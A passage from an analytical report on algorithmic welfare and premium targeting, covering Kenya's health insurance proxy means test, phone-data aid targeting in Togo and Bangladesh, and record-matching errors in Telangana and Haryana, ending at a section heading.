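In a least-squares regression, the strength of regression towards the mean depends only on R-squared. If a household's log consumption is a distance d below the average, the estimate will typically be only R² × d below it. Without logarithms, a household that consumes a fraction k of the typical amount gets an estimate of about k^R² of that amount. If a household consumes 30% of the typical amount and R-squared is 0.46, the estimate is 0.3^0.46, or 57%, nearly twice the true figure. With an R-squared of 0.66, the estimate is 45%, one and a half times the true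 figure. A household that consumes three times the typical amount gets an estimate of 1.7 times at the lower R-squared and 2.1 times at the higher one. Only asking better questions corrects this error, because adding households to the survey doesn't.

How much harm this does depends on what the government uses the estimates for. A programme that pays the 40% of households with the lowest estimates uses only their order, and squeezing every estimate towards the middle does not change that order. The programme will still pick many of the wrong households, because the answers are too weak a guide to who is poor. A programme that charges everyone a percentage of the estimate will send out wrong bills because of the squeeze. Stretching the estimates back out would correct the averages at both ends, but it would also stretch the random errors, which would more than double at an R-squared of 0.46.

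### Kenya's health insurance premiums

By 2023 about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). In October 2024 the government replaced the old public insurer with the Social Health Authority (SHA) and made registration compulsory. Employers deduct 2.75% of a salaried worker's gross pay. The other 83% of the workforce is informal, so the authority estimates those households' incomes with a proxy means test and charges 2.75% of the estimate, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Informal workers who joined the old scheme had paid a flat 500 shillings.

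The government published the general formula in March 2024 but not the questions behind it. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, asked for the details, and the authority responded only after the country's Ombudsman ordered it to. In November 2025 the authority listed the 43 variables and named the survey, a 2021 study of 17,000 households, but withheld the weights. The reporters, working with The Guardian, obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. The system is an ordinary linear regression, with one set of weights for towns and another for the countryside, although press coverage generally calls it AI.

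The reporters fitted the formula to 80% of the households and tested it on the rest. R-squared was 0.66 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones, which is about normal for such formulas elsewhere. Among the poorest households, the formula overestimated the consumption of 80% and got 16% right. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the wealthiest. The exclusion error, the share of households in a group that the formula wrongly placed above it, was 39% for the poorest 40% of households and more than half for the poorest quarter.

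The formula was more likely to rate poor households as better off than they were if they had electricity, lived in richer counties, consisted mostly of women, or had a head who had finished secondary school. Many of these households probably used to have higher incomes, since people keep a diploma and a power connection after their income falls. The survey includes an elderly farming couple in Murang'a County who sometimes skip meals. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times the right amount, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and the head of the household once completed a year of vocational school.

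### What one family would pay

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes an illustrative household from the same county, a couple with two children who grow maize. Their income is 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates 18,500. Owning their house adds 3,287 shillings to the estimate, a phone adds 2,970 and electricity adds 2,139, while the iron roof subtracts 1,710. These amounts are simplified, because in a logarithmic formula the effect of each answer depends on the others. The household has had a bad harvest, but the form has no question about harvests.

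The family would owe 303 shillings a month on their real income (2.75% of 11,000), but they owe 509 on the estimate. The extra 206 shillings a month adds up to about 2,500 a year and raises the premium to 4.6% of their income. The old flat fee of 500 shillings was unfair to the poor, which is the authority's main argument for the reform. But the error in the estimate wipes out this family's whole gain, and they pay 9 shillings a month more than before.

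People may also have to pay for the year in advance. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi, broke her leg and needed an operation. The Elephant reports that the hospital told her to pay 7,800 shillings first, which is twelve months of premiums at 650 shillings. A premium of 650 shillings implies a household income of about 23,600 shillings a month.

### The warning and the attempted repair

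Officials knew about the problem before the launch. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the team could either assess the poor correctly and undercharge the rich, or assess the rich correctly and overcharge the poor. The government chose the second. Khaoya said a rich person who pays too little will never admit it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal. That makes some sense as a way to find errors, but it relies on the poorest households to find them. One woman in Nairobi who appealed through an automated line was refused without a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

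The authority hired the consultancy IDinsight to evaluate the system. In late September 2024, days before the launch, IDinsight called the formula "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". Its report found that the survey had too few households from the poorest areas and predated several economic shocks. Without new survey data, the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

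Without a new national survey, the consultants tried to adjust the system. They proposed sorting households into low, middle and high incomes first and then into narrower bands. They also added fixed rules, such as moving every household whose head was retired or not working into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. They expected predictions for low-income households to improve by 7% but declined to guarantee any overall improvement. When the reporters rebuilt the adjusted version, it placed 47% of households in the correct band, down from 54%, and overcharged more low-income households than the original.

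The reporters' test may be a little unfair to the consultants, who had collected some fresh data to correct for an outdated survey. The reporters compared the result with that same survey, so a correction for four years of change can look like an error. Nobody has published a test against recent incomes, and it isn't clear that the adjusted formula was ever used. A year after the launch, the authority's official disclosure still described the original formula.

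### How far to trust the reconstruction

The reporters did not have the authority's weights, and the authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways it did not disclose. Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction. The reporters also noted that their R-squared figures resembled those in a working paper by at least one of the tool's early developers. That paper appears to be Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), in *Social protection in Kenya*, which reported a lower exclusion error of 25.9% for the bottom 40%. Its authors withdrew it in May 2026, the month the investigation came out, so it is now weak support for either side.

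Some families also look very poor in the survey because they forgot to mention part of their spending, which makes the formula's overestimates look larger than they are. In real use, people fill in the form themselves, and some will leave out a fridge or a phone, which would lower their premiums. The authority says it tries to take answers from government databases where it can. That would reduce cheating but also bring the errors in those databases into the premium.

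These doubts have little effect on the central finding, because any regression with an R-squared near 0.5 will greatly overestimate how well off the poorest are, whatever its exact weights.

The authority replied on 6 May 2026, two days after publication. According to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, it said that proxy means testing was a recognised method that countries such as Colombia and Indonesia also use, that the state pays for households it has identified as destitute, and that anyone can ask for a review. It also said that 92% of informal households had premiums of 850 shillings or less: 45% between 300 and 500, and 47% between 501 and 850.

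Those figures show what people are charged but not what they earn, so they can't show whether the charges are right. The charges for the larger group imply that the formula estimated those households' incomes at roughly 18,200 to 30,900 shillings a month. The authority presents the concentration in the lower bands as evidence of fairness, but a formula that compresses its estimates into a narrow range would also produce that concentration.

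People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) reports that the authority also said some of the questions the reporters highlighted do not affect current premiums. This is hard to reconcile with the list of variables the authority had supplied, and a formula with fewer variables would normally predict less well. Africa Uncensored replied that the statement did not refute its findings.

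Most members are not paying. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) reports that at the end of March 2026 the scheme had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, and 4.78 million active contributors. High premiums can't be the whole reason, since few informal workers paid into the old scheme either. But members who fall behind can lose hospital cover, so overestimating their income can leave them without it.

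### Phone records in Togo and elsewhere

A government without a recent household survey may be able to estimate poverty from phone records, because people with more money use their phones differently and machine learning can detect the patterns. The best-known attempt was in Togo, which launched a cash programme called Novissi in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The government had no register of poor households. To expand the programme into rural areas, researchers trained a model on survey answers matched to phone records, and the programme sent money by phone to the subscribers with the lowest predicted consumption.

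Aiken, Bellue and colleagues evaluated the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). It made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the alternatives the government was considering, which selected people by where they lived. The researchers estimated that it made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than a method using a full register of households would have. Togo had no such register, so the first comparison was the relevant one during an emergency.

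Later work suggests that Togo was a favourable case. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis in Togo, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Afghanistan. The correlation between predicted and actual consumption ranged from 0.09 to 0.54 and was highest in Togo. For income, the correlation was close to zero in all four countries. In the two countries with national samples, the correlation for household assets was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally but only 0.32 to 0.37 within rural areas. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from distinguishing towns from villages, which is little help to a programme that has already chosen a poor rural district.

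Food security was also hard to predict, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.17. Phone records reflect a family's long-term economic standing better than whether it has enough to eat this month, which emergency programmes often need to know.

### Surveys, phones and neighbours in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing aid recipients in the Cox's Bazar district of Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly wanted to give about $300 each to the poorest 21% of households. The study measured the consumption of 5,006 households and checked which of them each method would have picked. The methods were a proxy means test with 45 variables, a machine learning model using 1,578 measures of phone use, and a neighbourhood meeting at which 12 to 25 residents agreed on who was worst off.

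The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, the phone model 32% and the meetings 26%. A lottery would have found 21%. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical programme with a budget of $21,000 in a population of 1,000 households, 210 of them poor. The programme selects 210 households and gives each $100.

| Method | Poor households paid, out of 210 | Money reaching poor households |
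|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 109 | $10,920 |
| Phone model | 67 | $6,720 |
| Neighbourhood meeting | 55 | $5,460 |
| Lottery | 44 | $4,410 |
| $21 to every household | 210 | $4,410 |

The proxy means test is clearly the most accurate, but it still misses 101 of the 210 poor households. Even this result is close to a best case, because the researchers fitted the formula to a survey from the same place and month and did not exclude questions that applicants could easily lie about. More sophisticated methods did not improve accuracy. A plain regression found 51% of the poorest households, while a random forest, a more flexible machine learning method, found 48%. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) prefers random forests and a simpler yes-or-no model to ordinary regression, so the best method may vary with the data. In Bangladesh, however, the gap between methods was small compared with the number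 of people they all missed.

Neighbours did badly partly because the researchers judged accuracy by consumption, while the neighbours had been asked to find the households with the lowest social and economic status. Neighbours were also more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers. If a widow without family support deserves help even though she consumes slightly more than a large household does, some of the choices counted as errors were correct.

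Letting local people identify the poor also has risks. In 2020/21, Kenyan counties used village elders and health volunteers to list poor families for subsidised health insurance. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* found that politicians had influenced some lists to reward supporters. The scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed biometric registration, and many did not know they were on the list.

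The proxy means test is more accurate but costs more, because officials have to visit every household to ask the questions. If the phone model in the invented programme costs almost nothing to run, the proxy means test delivers more money to the poor only when the visits use less than about 38% of the budget (1 − 32/52), or $8 a household. With a budget of only $5 for each household screened, the limit would be about $1.90. Aiken and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fuller model that counts the welfare of everyone paid. They estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that spread a small budget over a large population.

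### How quickly the formulas age

All these tests measure accuracy at about the time of the survey, but governments keep using the weights for years. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) reports that in Burkina Faso a proxy means test was at first more accurate than community choice, but its accuracy fell faster, and after just one year community choice was more accurate. One reason was that neighbours considered things that predicted who would be poor later.

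Poverty estimates can become wrong because a household's answers change or because those answers no longer predict consumption in the same way. If a family sells a fridge that the register still lists, another visit can correct the record. But a formula might add 25% to the estimate for owning a smartphone because mostly better-off people had one when the formula was built. If cheap phones then reach poor villages, the formula will add 25% to the estimate of each new owner, even if that family consumes no more than before. Correcting this error requires a new survey to update the formula, because the register's answers are already accurate.

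Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock separated these two effects in *Moving targets* (2023), using surveys from six countries, and found that accuracy fell by between one and two percentage points a year, more slowly than in Burkina Faso. The decline is probably less steady in a country that has been through a pandemic and a sharp rise in living costs, as Kenya had between its survey and its launch.

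An outdated formula can lower a family's bill as well as raise it. If prices and wages have risen since the survey and nobody adjusts the formula, its income estimates will generally be too low in today's shillings, and so will the premiums. A family whose wages have kept up with prices then pays less than 2.75% of its income. A family whose earnings collapsed during the pandemic pays more than that, because the formula estimates income from things like its house and radio, which haven't changed.

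### Targeted or universal benefits

The World Bank has long promoted proxy means tests for directing limited funds to the poorest people. Its case rests largely on accuracy comparisons like the one in Bangladesh and on the arithmetic in the table. With the same budget, a proxy means test gets about two and a half times as much money to the poor as an equal payment to everyone. Supporters accept that the method is crude but argue that the alternatives, including letting communities choose recipients, are usually worse. But according to one of the reporters' sources, the Bank was among the organisations that warned Kenya its system would struggle with irregular incomes.

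Critics focus on the poor families that the formulas miss. The social policy specialist Stephen Kidd has argued for years that governments should pay whole groups, such as all children or all older people. In *Exclusion by design*, a study for the International Labour Organization, Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017) attribute the exclusion of poor families to the method itself as well as to careless officials. A report commissioned by the Australian government's aid agency found that formulas in four countries would have missed between 44% and 71% of the poor.

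The critics also have evidence from programmes in operation. A report published by the Church of Sweden found that four universal schemes had exclusion errors below 10%. Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's payment for children had errors below 2%. South Africa uses a simple means test to keep out the better-off and pays over 70% of children and older people. Its errors were 8% for the old-age grant and 13% for the child grant.

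These figures are not directly comparable. A universal pension reaches nearly every older person because it does not select by income, and it costs far more than a programme for the poorest fifth. Georgia, Mongolia and South Africa also keep better records than many of the countries that rely on proxy means tests. Still, the South African grants suggest a compromise. Screening out only the richest third or so leaves most poor families well below the cut-off, where an error in the estimate is less likely to exclude them.

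The two sides also disagree about whether the budget is fixed. The World Bank's arithmetic holds it constant, while supporters of universal schemes answer that budgets depend on politics and that voters are more willing to pay for a benefit they receive themselves. An accuracy test can't settle that disagreement, but it can count the poor families that a targeted scheme will refuse. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023) point out in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* that this count leaves out how poor those families are. Missing a household just under the line does much less harm than missing one with nothing to eat, yet both add the same amount to the error rate.

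In July 2026 President William Ruto announced that Kenya would drop its means-tested funding for students and fund all of them, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). He said the old model had nearly closed most of the universities, not that it had misjudged families. Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to reconsider the health scheme too, but the government maintains that the scheme is widening access to care.

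## Investigations of data matching in Indian welfare

A government without income records can also look up what a family owns. If another department's register lists a car or a shop in the family's name, an official can refuse the benefit without predicting anything. The Indian states of Telangana and Haryana have linked their registers to do this for millions of people. The public knows about the results mostly from journalists, court files and ministers' answers in the state assemblies.

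### How Samagra Vedika joins the records

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, began in 2016 as a way for the Hyderabad police to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and was using it for most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), also published by Al Jazeera. A private company, Posidex Technologies, supplied the software.

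To qualify for a ration card, a family must have an income below 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It may not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, and no member may have a regular job. These rules are simple, but working out who owns which car is hard.

A technical explainer by Amnesty International describes how the software matches records. The state wanted to link its databases of vehicles, houses and land, electricity and water connections, old-age pensions and ration cards, which have no common ID number. All of them contain names and addresses, but only some include fathers' names and birth dates. The same man may be listed as N Radha Murali Krishna in one database and N Radha Muralee Krishna in another.

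The state had more than 380 million records. Comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so this kind of software first groups records that look roughly alike and compares only those within a group. It then scores each pair for similarity, and a machine learning model determines whether the score is high enough to count as a match. Finally, it combines the matched pairs into profiles, one per person. In the simplest version of this last step, a single wrong match merges all the information about two people, so one person's profile can list a stranger's car and house.

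Amnesty argues that a state that buys matching software to save money has a reason to set a low cut-off for matches. A low cut-off catches more car owners but also wrongly links more families to property they don't own. Amnesty notes that Telangana's presentation to the World Bank began with reducing leakage and mentioned false accusations only much later. The incentive is real, but nobody outside the state and the company knows which cut-off Telangana chose.

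Throughout 2023, Amnesty tried to audit EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. It planned to send the software invented records and study which ones it linked, but the price was too high and the audit never took place. The state's IT department had already refused journalists' requests for the source code and data formats, saying that Posidex had "rights over" them. Indian law lets officials withhold trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies releasing them, and according to Amnesty, the department never considered whether one did.

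### Bismillah Bee and the car

Before 2016, officials decided ration card applications by visiting families and inspecting documents. Visits remained compulsory afterwards, but officials also had to check whether the Samagra Vedika software approved the family. They could accept its result, or overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Officially, the software only flagged cases, but accepting a flag took officials less work than overruling it.

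Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in Hyderabad with 12 relatives. The state cancelled her family's ration card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for years and rejected it in 2021 on the grounds that her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller who was then ill with mouth cancer, and the car belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali.

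With help from ASEEM, a local charity, she obtained the car's registration number and found its real owner. Officials agreed that the match was wrong but refused her again, saying the family's income was over the limit, which the reporters say was untrue. By January 2024 she had gone without subsidised food for more than seven years. The card had entitled her and her husband to up to 12 kg of rice at one rupee a kilo, when the market price was about 40. The wrong match explains the 2021 refusal, but not necessarily the original cancellation.

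Maher Bee's family applied for a card in 2018, and the state rejected the application in 2021, also because of a car. Her husband has a leg paralysed by polio and cannot drive. She told the reporters that she was buying subsidised rice from dealers who had diverted it, at about three times the official price. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found her eligible, but she would have to wait until the state next issued cards. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead* reports that the court also found a second petitioner eligible and that both were still waiting.

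The reporters confirmed three wrongful refusals out of about ten listed in a petition to India's Supreme Court. These cases show how the system fails and how that harms a family but, like the Ugandan fieldwork, they can't show how often this happens.

### The cancelled cards and the Supreme Court

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The state at first called them all fraudulent claims.

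Samagra Vedika can't be responsible for all of these cancellations. The state adopted it only in 2016, and the state's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise. Deccan Herald reported that the state had applied 17 criteria, and that the families' lawyer blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers as well as the algorithm. Jharkhand deleted ration cards in bulk without matching software of this kind. But wrong matches probably played a large part in Hyderabad. An official there told Siasat.com, in *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*, that the state had refused people because it found that they had four-wheelers or paid a lot of property tax. Both findings depend on linking a family to the right record.

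S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court dismissed the case because the Covid-19 lockdown had ended. On 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check in the field every card it had cancelled under central government directives from 2016 (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, 2022). It also ordered the state's most senior official to explain under oath what field checks, if any, had come before the cancellations. The judges told the state's lawyer, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, 2022).

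This recheck produced a count of errors out of a known number of cases, which an investigation alone can almost never provide. The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

The Pulitzer Center's reporters concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. The evidence doesn't support that minimum, because 7.5% is the share among families who applied for a recheck, and only about a quarter of the 1.9 million households that lost their cards did. If none of the other families were eligible and the unprocessed applications were like the processed ones, about 37,000 cancellations were wrong, or 2% of the total. If the families who didn't apply were eligible at the same rate as those who did, the number would be about 143,000. Many families had never received notice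 of the cancellation and may not have heard about the recheck either. The recheck also measured eligibility in 2022, up to six years after the state cancelled the card, and a family's income can change a lot in that time.

A local figure fits the lower end of the range. In Medchal district, next to Hyderabad, the state deleted 95,040 cards and after verification found about 983 families eligible, according to a fact-check by Parasa. That is about 1% of all deleted cards, and it isn't comparable with the 7.5%, which has a different denominator.

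Responsibility for the cancellations is hard to assign. Telangana attributed them to a national exercise. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that identifying ineligible cards is up to the states and that it had advised them to verify properly, including in the field.

### What the state says about accuracy

Telangana has called the software highly precise and said it "never misses the right match" while producing the fewest false ones. No matching software can do both with records like these. The state has also said that the software attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that the state has corrected most of those errors. It didn't say 5% of what. If it meant 5% of the cancelled cards, up to 93,000 families would have lost their cards because of someone else's property.

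In January 2024 Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the IT department, told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the algorithm filtered spurious applications "by up to 95 percent", compared with 84% before. That figure seems to be the share of ineligible applicants the system catches, which does not show how many eligible families it refuses. Ranjan also said that Al Jazeera had found only one genuine applicant whom the system excluded. By then the state's own recheck had approved 15,471 families, though some of them may have lost their cards for reasons other than a bad match.

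His better argument is that the old method was worse. He told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is plausible, and the Kenyan lists that politicians used to reward their supporters are an example. But no one has published a comparison of the two methods on the same families. Ranjan said that departments had tested samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but he did not release the tests.

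### New cards since 2024

Telangana's government, which took office in December 2023, soon invited applications for new ration cards and screened them with the same software, South First reported. Two million people had applied through an earlier drive. By July 2025, applications that year had passed 2.8 million and the state had approved more than 360,000 cards, according to Murthy (2025), in *Telangana*.

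The state now also sends teams to applicants' homes to look for vehicles and check electricity bills, as Siasat.com reported in *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door*. Such a visit could have cleared up Bismillah Bee's case in a few minutes, if the official trusted what they saw over the database. Telangana had about 9 million cards when these checks began. It now has 10.5 million, covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug*. Some of the extra 1.5 million must belong to families the state had wrongly refused, but many will belong to couples who married and set up their own households.

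Posidex also helped build a Telangana service that checks whether pensioners are still alive by comparing their faces with official photographs. The Reporters' Collective's *Top ECI official confirm voter data leak* reports that the photographs came from voter records. The Election Commission had let the state use these records in 2015 to link voter IDs with Aadhaar. A Supreme Court order stopped the linking that year, but nobody required the state to delete the data.

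### Haryana's family ID

Haryana, in northern India, gives every family an eight-digit number called the Parivar Pehchan Patra, or family ID. The state launched it in 2019 and a year later made it compulsory for anyone who wanted welfare. Data-entry operators in the villages collected Aadhaar numbers, bank accounts and proofs of age. The state then used the Aadhaar numbers to find the same people in its registers of births, deaths, property, electricity use and income tax.

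Haryana had the shared ID number that Telangana lacked, but it still recorded living people as dead. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that Dhuli Chand was 102 when his pension of a few thousand rupees a month stopped in 2022. His family went to the district offices at least ten times. In September he put on wedding clothes and rode through Rohtak on a chariot with a brass band, carrying a placard that said he was alive. He then met a local politician, and the state restored his pension.

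Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, lost their pensions the same way and swore an affidavit that they were alive. In July 2022 the family ID database changed their status to "Alive", but another government database still listed them as dead, so their pensions didn't resume until about six months after they had stopped. Daya Kor's widow's pension stopped because the register of families listed her and her nine-year-old granddaughter as each earning 600,000 rupees a year. To correct the entry, the family needed an income certificate, which they couldn't get without a correct family ID.

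It isn't known how such entries arose. The state said it used "logic-based artificial intelligence" where neither databases nor a visit could establish a family's income, but it has not published the logic. It also didn't answer the reporters' formal requests about the design of the database, or Dhuli Chand's request to know why it had marked him dead.

### How many pensioners lost money

In August 2023 the chief minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, told the state assembly that Haryana had halted 63,353 old-age pensions because of family ID data and, after checking, had restored 44,050 of them. Of the other 19,303 pensioners, 17,661 were in the official register of deaths. Khattar's website (2023) presents this as evidence that the programme corrects itself. By these figures, however, only about 30% of the flags were right, and the state had stopped paying before it checked.

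Khattar stressed that the families had declared the data themselves. That may explain some of the wrong incomes, but it is unlikely to explain why a living man was recorded as dead.

An earlier count also covers widows and disabled people. According to the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), a written reply to a member, the state had withheld 104,655 pensions of all kinds by 18 February 2023 and restored 67,614 (65%) of them. More than a third of the withheld pensions were in one district, Yamunanagar, where the state restored 90%, compared with 50% in the rest of the state. A bad batch of data would explain this, although the reply gives no reason.

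These totals are easy to confuse with a much larger one from the Pulitzer Center's reporters, who write that Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people in three years because they were "dead". Most of them probably were dead. An officer told Gayatri, who had reported that total earlier, that the state stops old-age pensions mostly because the recipient has died, and sometimes because staff cannot trace the person. The yearly figures in the Haryana Assembly's *Number Pension Beneficiaries* support the officer's account. In 2022 the state ended about 72,000 old-age pensions because of death, or 3.6% of roughly 2 million pensioners, which is a normal death rate for people over 60.

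The number of people wrongly recorded as dead is smaller but still in the thousands. Between July 2021 and August 2023, the state received 7,583 "Mark as Alive" requests through the family ID website. If pension stops were spread evenly through each year, it stopped about 180,000 pensions for death over the same months, which would put the error rate at about 4%. The true rate could be lower, because some requests may have come from people without pensions, or higher, because some people never found the form.

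Official figures can also understate the problem. The yearly tables, which run to December 2023, show only 5,647 pensions stopped in 2022 for reasons other than death. They probably leave out pensions that the state stopped and later restored, which are the ones it stopped wrongly.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale with ration cards. In December 2022 Haryana stopped the cards of 960,235 families. Within about two months it had reissued 130,068 after requests for another check, according to a second Haryana Assembly reply with the same title. A later government statement in ThePrint puts the number at about 230,000, or 24% of the cards stopped. Both numbers depend on which families asked for another check.

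Khattar's strongest defence is that the database also finds people who were missing out. By August 2023 the state had used it to start old-age pensions for 103,828 people who hadn't applied, and had added a net 967,000 ration cards since January 2022. But another 18,871 people, about one in ten of those put forward for a pension, declined it because the information about them was wrong.

### Getting a record corrected

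Haryana lets people ask for corrections through a website, a separate grievance portal, or a call centre and email address, and aims to settle each request within 30 days. By 15 February 2024 the website alone had received 8.4 million requests, according to Haryana Assembly's *Correction in Parivar Pehchan ID*, an average of more than one for each of the state's roughly 6.8 million families. Many were routine, including over a million changes of phone number, but the volume suggests how much work it takes to keep such a database up to date. The state counted 95% of the requests as addressed, but that figure doesn't show how many people got the correction they asked for, or whether it also reached the other databases, as Ram Chander's failed to do.

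People with access to the database could also tamper with it. An official inquiry found that someone had used three officials' logins to change the occupations in more than 50,000 family IDs, The Tribune reported. Khattar had earlier told the assembly that the state was bringing police cases against operators who had manipulated the facility for adding family members.

Errors have continued. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* reports that in July 2025 Mahavir Singh, aged 73, went to renew his pension and learned that he was listed as dead, along with his wife, who had died the year before. An official attributed the error to out-of-date Aadhaar details in the family ID. In the same district, the state approved a pension for unmarried people for Harpal Singh, who has a wife and two children, and then asked him for a marriage certificate to prove he was married. The Tribune's *Elderly woman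 attends redress camp to prove she is alive* describes how Bala Devi submitted two affidavits that she was alive without getting her pension back, and had to appear in person at a complaints camp.

The number of Haryana families that the state classes as poor fell from 5.24 million at the end of March 2025 to 4.19 million on 22 August, according to The Week's *Made BPL card scheme more transparent simpler Nayab Saini* (2025). Poverty can't have fallen by a fifth in five months, so either the old list included many families above the income limit of 180,000 rupees, or the new one leaves out many below it, or both. The Tribune's *Data errors in family IDs wipe out BPL benefits* reported that families in Sirsa district, where more than 34,000 below-poverty-line cards disappeared in the first half of the year, complained that the state had linked them to vehicles and land they didn't own. Nobody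 has ordered a recheck like the one the Supreme Court required in Telangana.

In February 2026 Khattar's successor, Nayab Singh Saini, told the assembly that the state had found discrepancies in the age, income or other details of nearly 130,000 pensioners. Opposition parties said that many had lost their pensions, but he insisted that the state was still paying everyone while it checked, according to Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026). If he is right, Haryana has reversed the default rule that took away Dhuli Chand's pension. Punjab Kesari's *Complete income verification through Gram Sabhas, says Haryana CM* (2026) reported that in May Saini told officials to complete the checks on family incomes through village assemblies. Neighbours there are likely to know whether a recorded income is wrong.

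## Case reports of automated decisions based on land records

Some families in Haryana lost benefits because, they said, the state had linked them to land they did not own. Farmers who are missing from a land register can lose a farm payment or the land itself. The most detailed accounts come from journalists in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, two states in southern India. Journalists sometimes refer to algorithms, but the systems they describe are databases, web forms and fixed rules. Greece, however, uses modern AI to check property contracts before they enter its land register.

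### The column for the person who farms

Andhra Pradesh put its land records online in 2015 in a portal called Meebhoomi. The paper village register had a column for the person who farmed each field, who might be a tenant. According to Pulitzer Center's *In Andhra Pradesh, Software Flaws Aid Land Grab* (2025), the portal fills this column with the owner's name. The evidence is second-hand, from PS Ajay, a land rights activist, who says revenue officials told him that when somebody updates the owner's name, the cultivator's name changes to match. Such a rule would delete correct entries about tenants even where the owner's name is right.

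No official has publicly confirmed the rule. Kumari Shaik Aaisha, a senior revenue officer in the Ankapalle area, commenting on some columns missing from the digital records, said the government had no use for so much detail. But the state also uses these records for disaster relief and farm subsidies, which depend on who farms a field. The state counts about 1.6 million tenant farmers, while a 2014 commission put the number at 2.4 million.

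In the hamlet of Gadabapalam, where members of the Gadaba tribe live, the portal now lists an Indian who lives abroad as both owner and cultivator of 23.4 acres. The villagers say their families have farmed the land for generations. A village officer's report says eight of them agreed to hand it over for money, but they say the report is false. They obtained the papers through a freedom of information request and found that some legally required signatures were missing. The head of the local land office did not answer the reporter's questions. The ownership dispute is therefore about what an official wrote, not about software, but the reported rule would explain how somebody who lives abroad came to be listed as the cultivator.

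In nearby Chatterjeepuram, farmers downloaded their records in April 2025 and found their names missing. They could show they had been listed only because they had kept a printout from 2016. Nobody has explained the change. Chakradhar Buddha of LibTech India, a group that studies technology in public services, told the reporter that every edit leaves a digital trace but only the head of the local land office can see it.

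### Transfers with no inquiry

Activists also told the Pulitzer Center that Andhra Pradesh now uses auto-mutation, with no inquiry, for sales registered online. Indian registration offices generally check that a deed is in order but not that the seller owns the land, so a forged sale could reach the land register before the real owner hears of it. This is a plausible risk, but the article does not describe anyone who lost land this way. Haryana's version is safer because it leaves time for objections before an official approves the change.

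An inquiry protects people only if the official is honest and careful. In Gadabapalam an official wrote a report that was false, if the villagers are right. But the inquiry left papers that the villagers could obtain and challenge, while a transfer without an inquiry might leave only the deed.

Slow mutations also do harm. A 2025 study by LibTech India and researchers at two European universities found that problems with mutation excluded as many as 40% from Andhra Pradesh's farm payments. The Pulitzer Center does not say what the 40% is a share of, but excluded farmers seem more likely than all farmers. Auto-mutation would help buyers who were waiting for an official to record the change, but not heirs whose families never applied for a mutation, because inheritance involves no sale to trigger the change. In Haryana, heirs accounted for most of the mismatches that surveyors found.

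### A form that cannot take the correction

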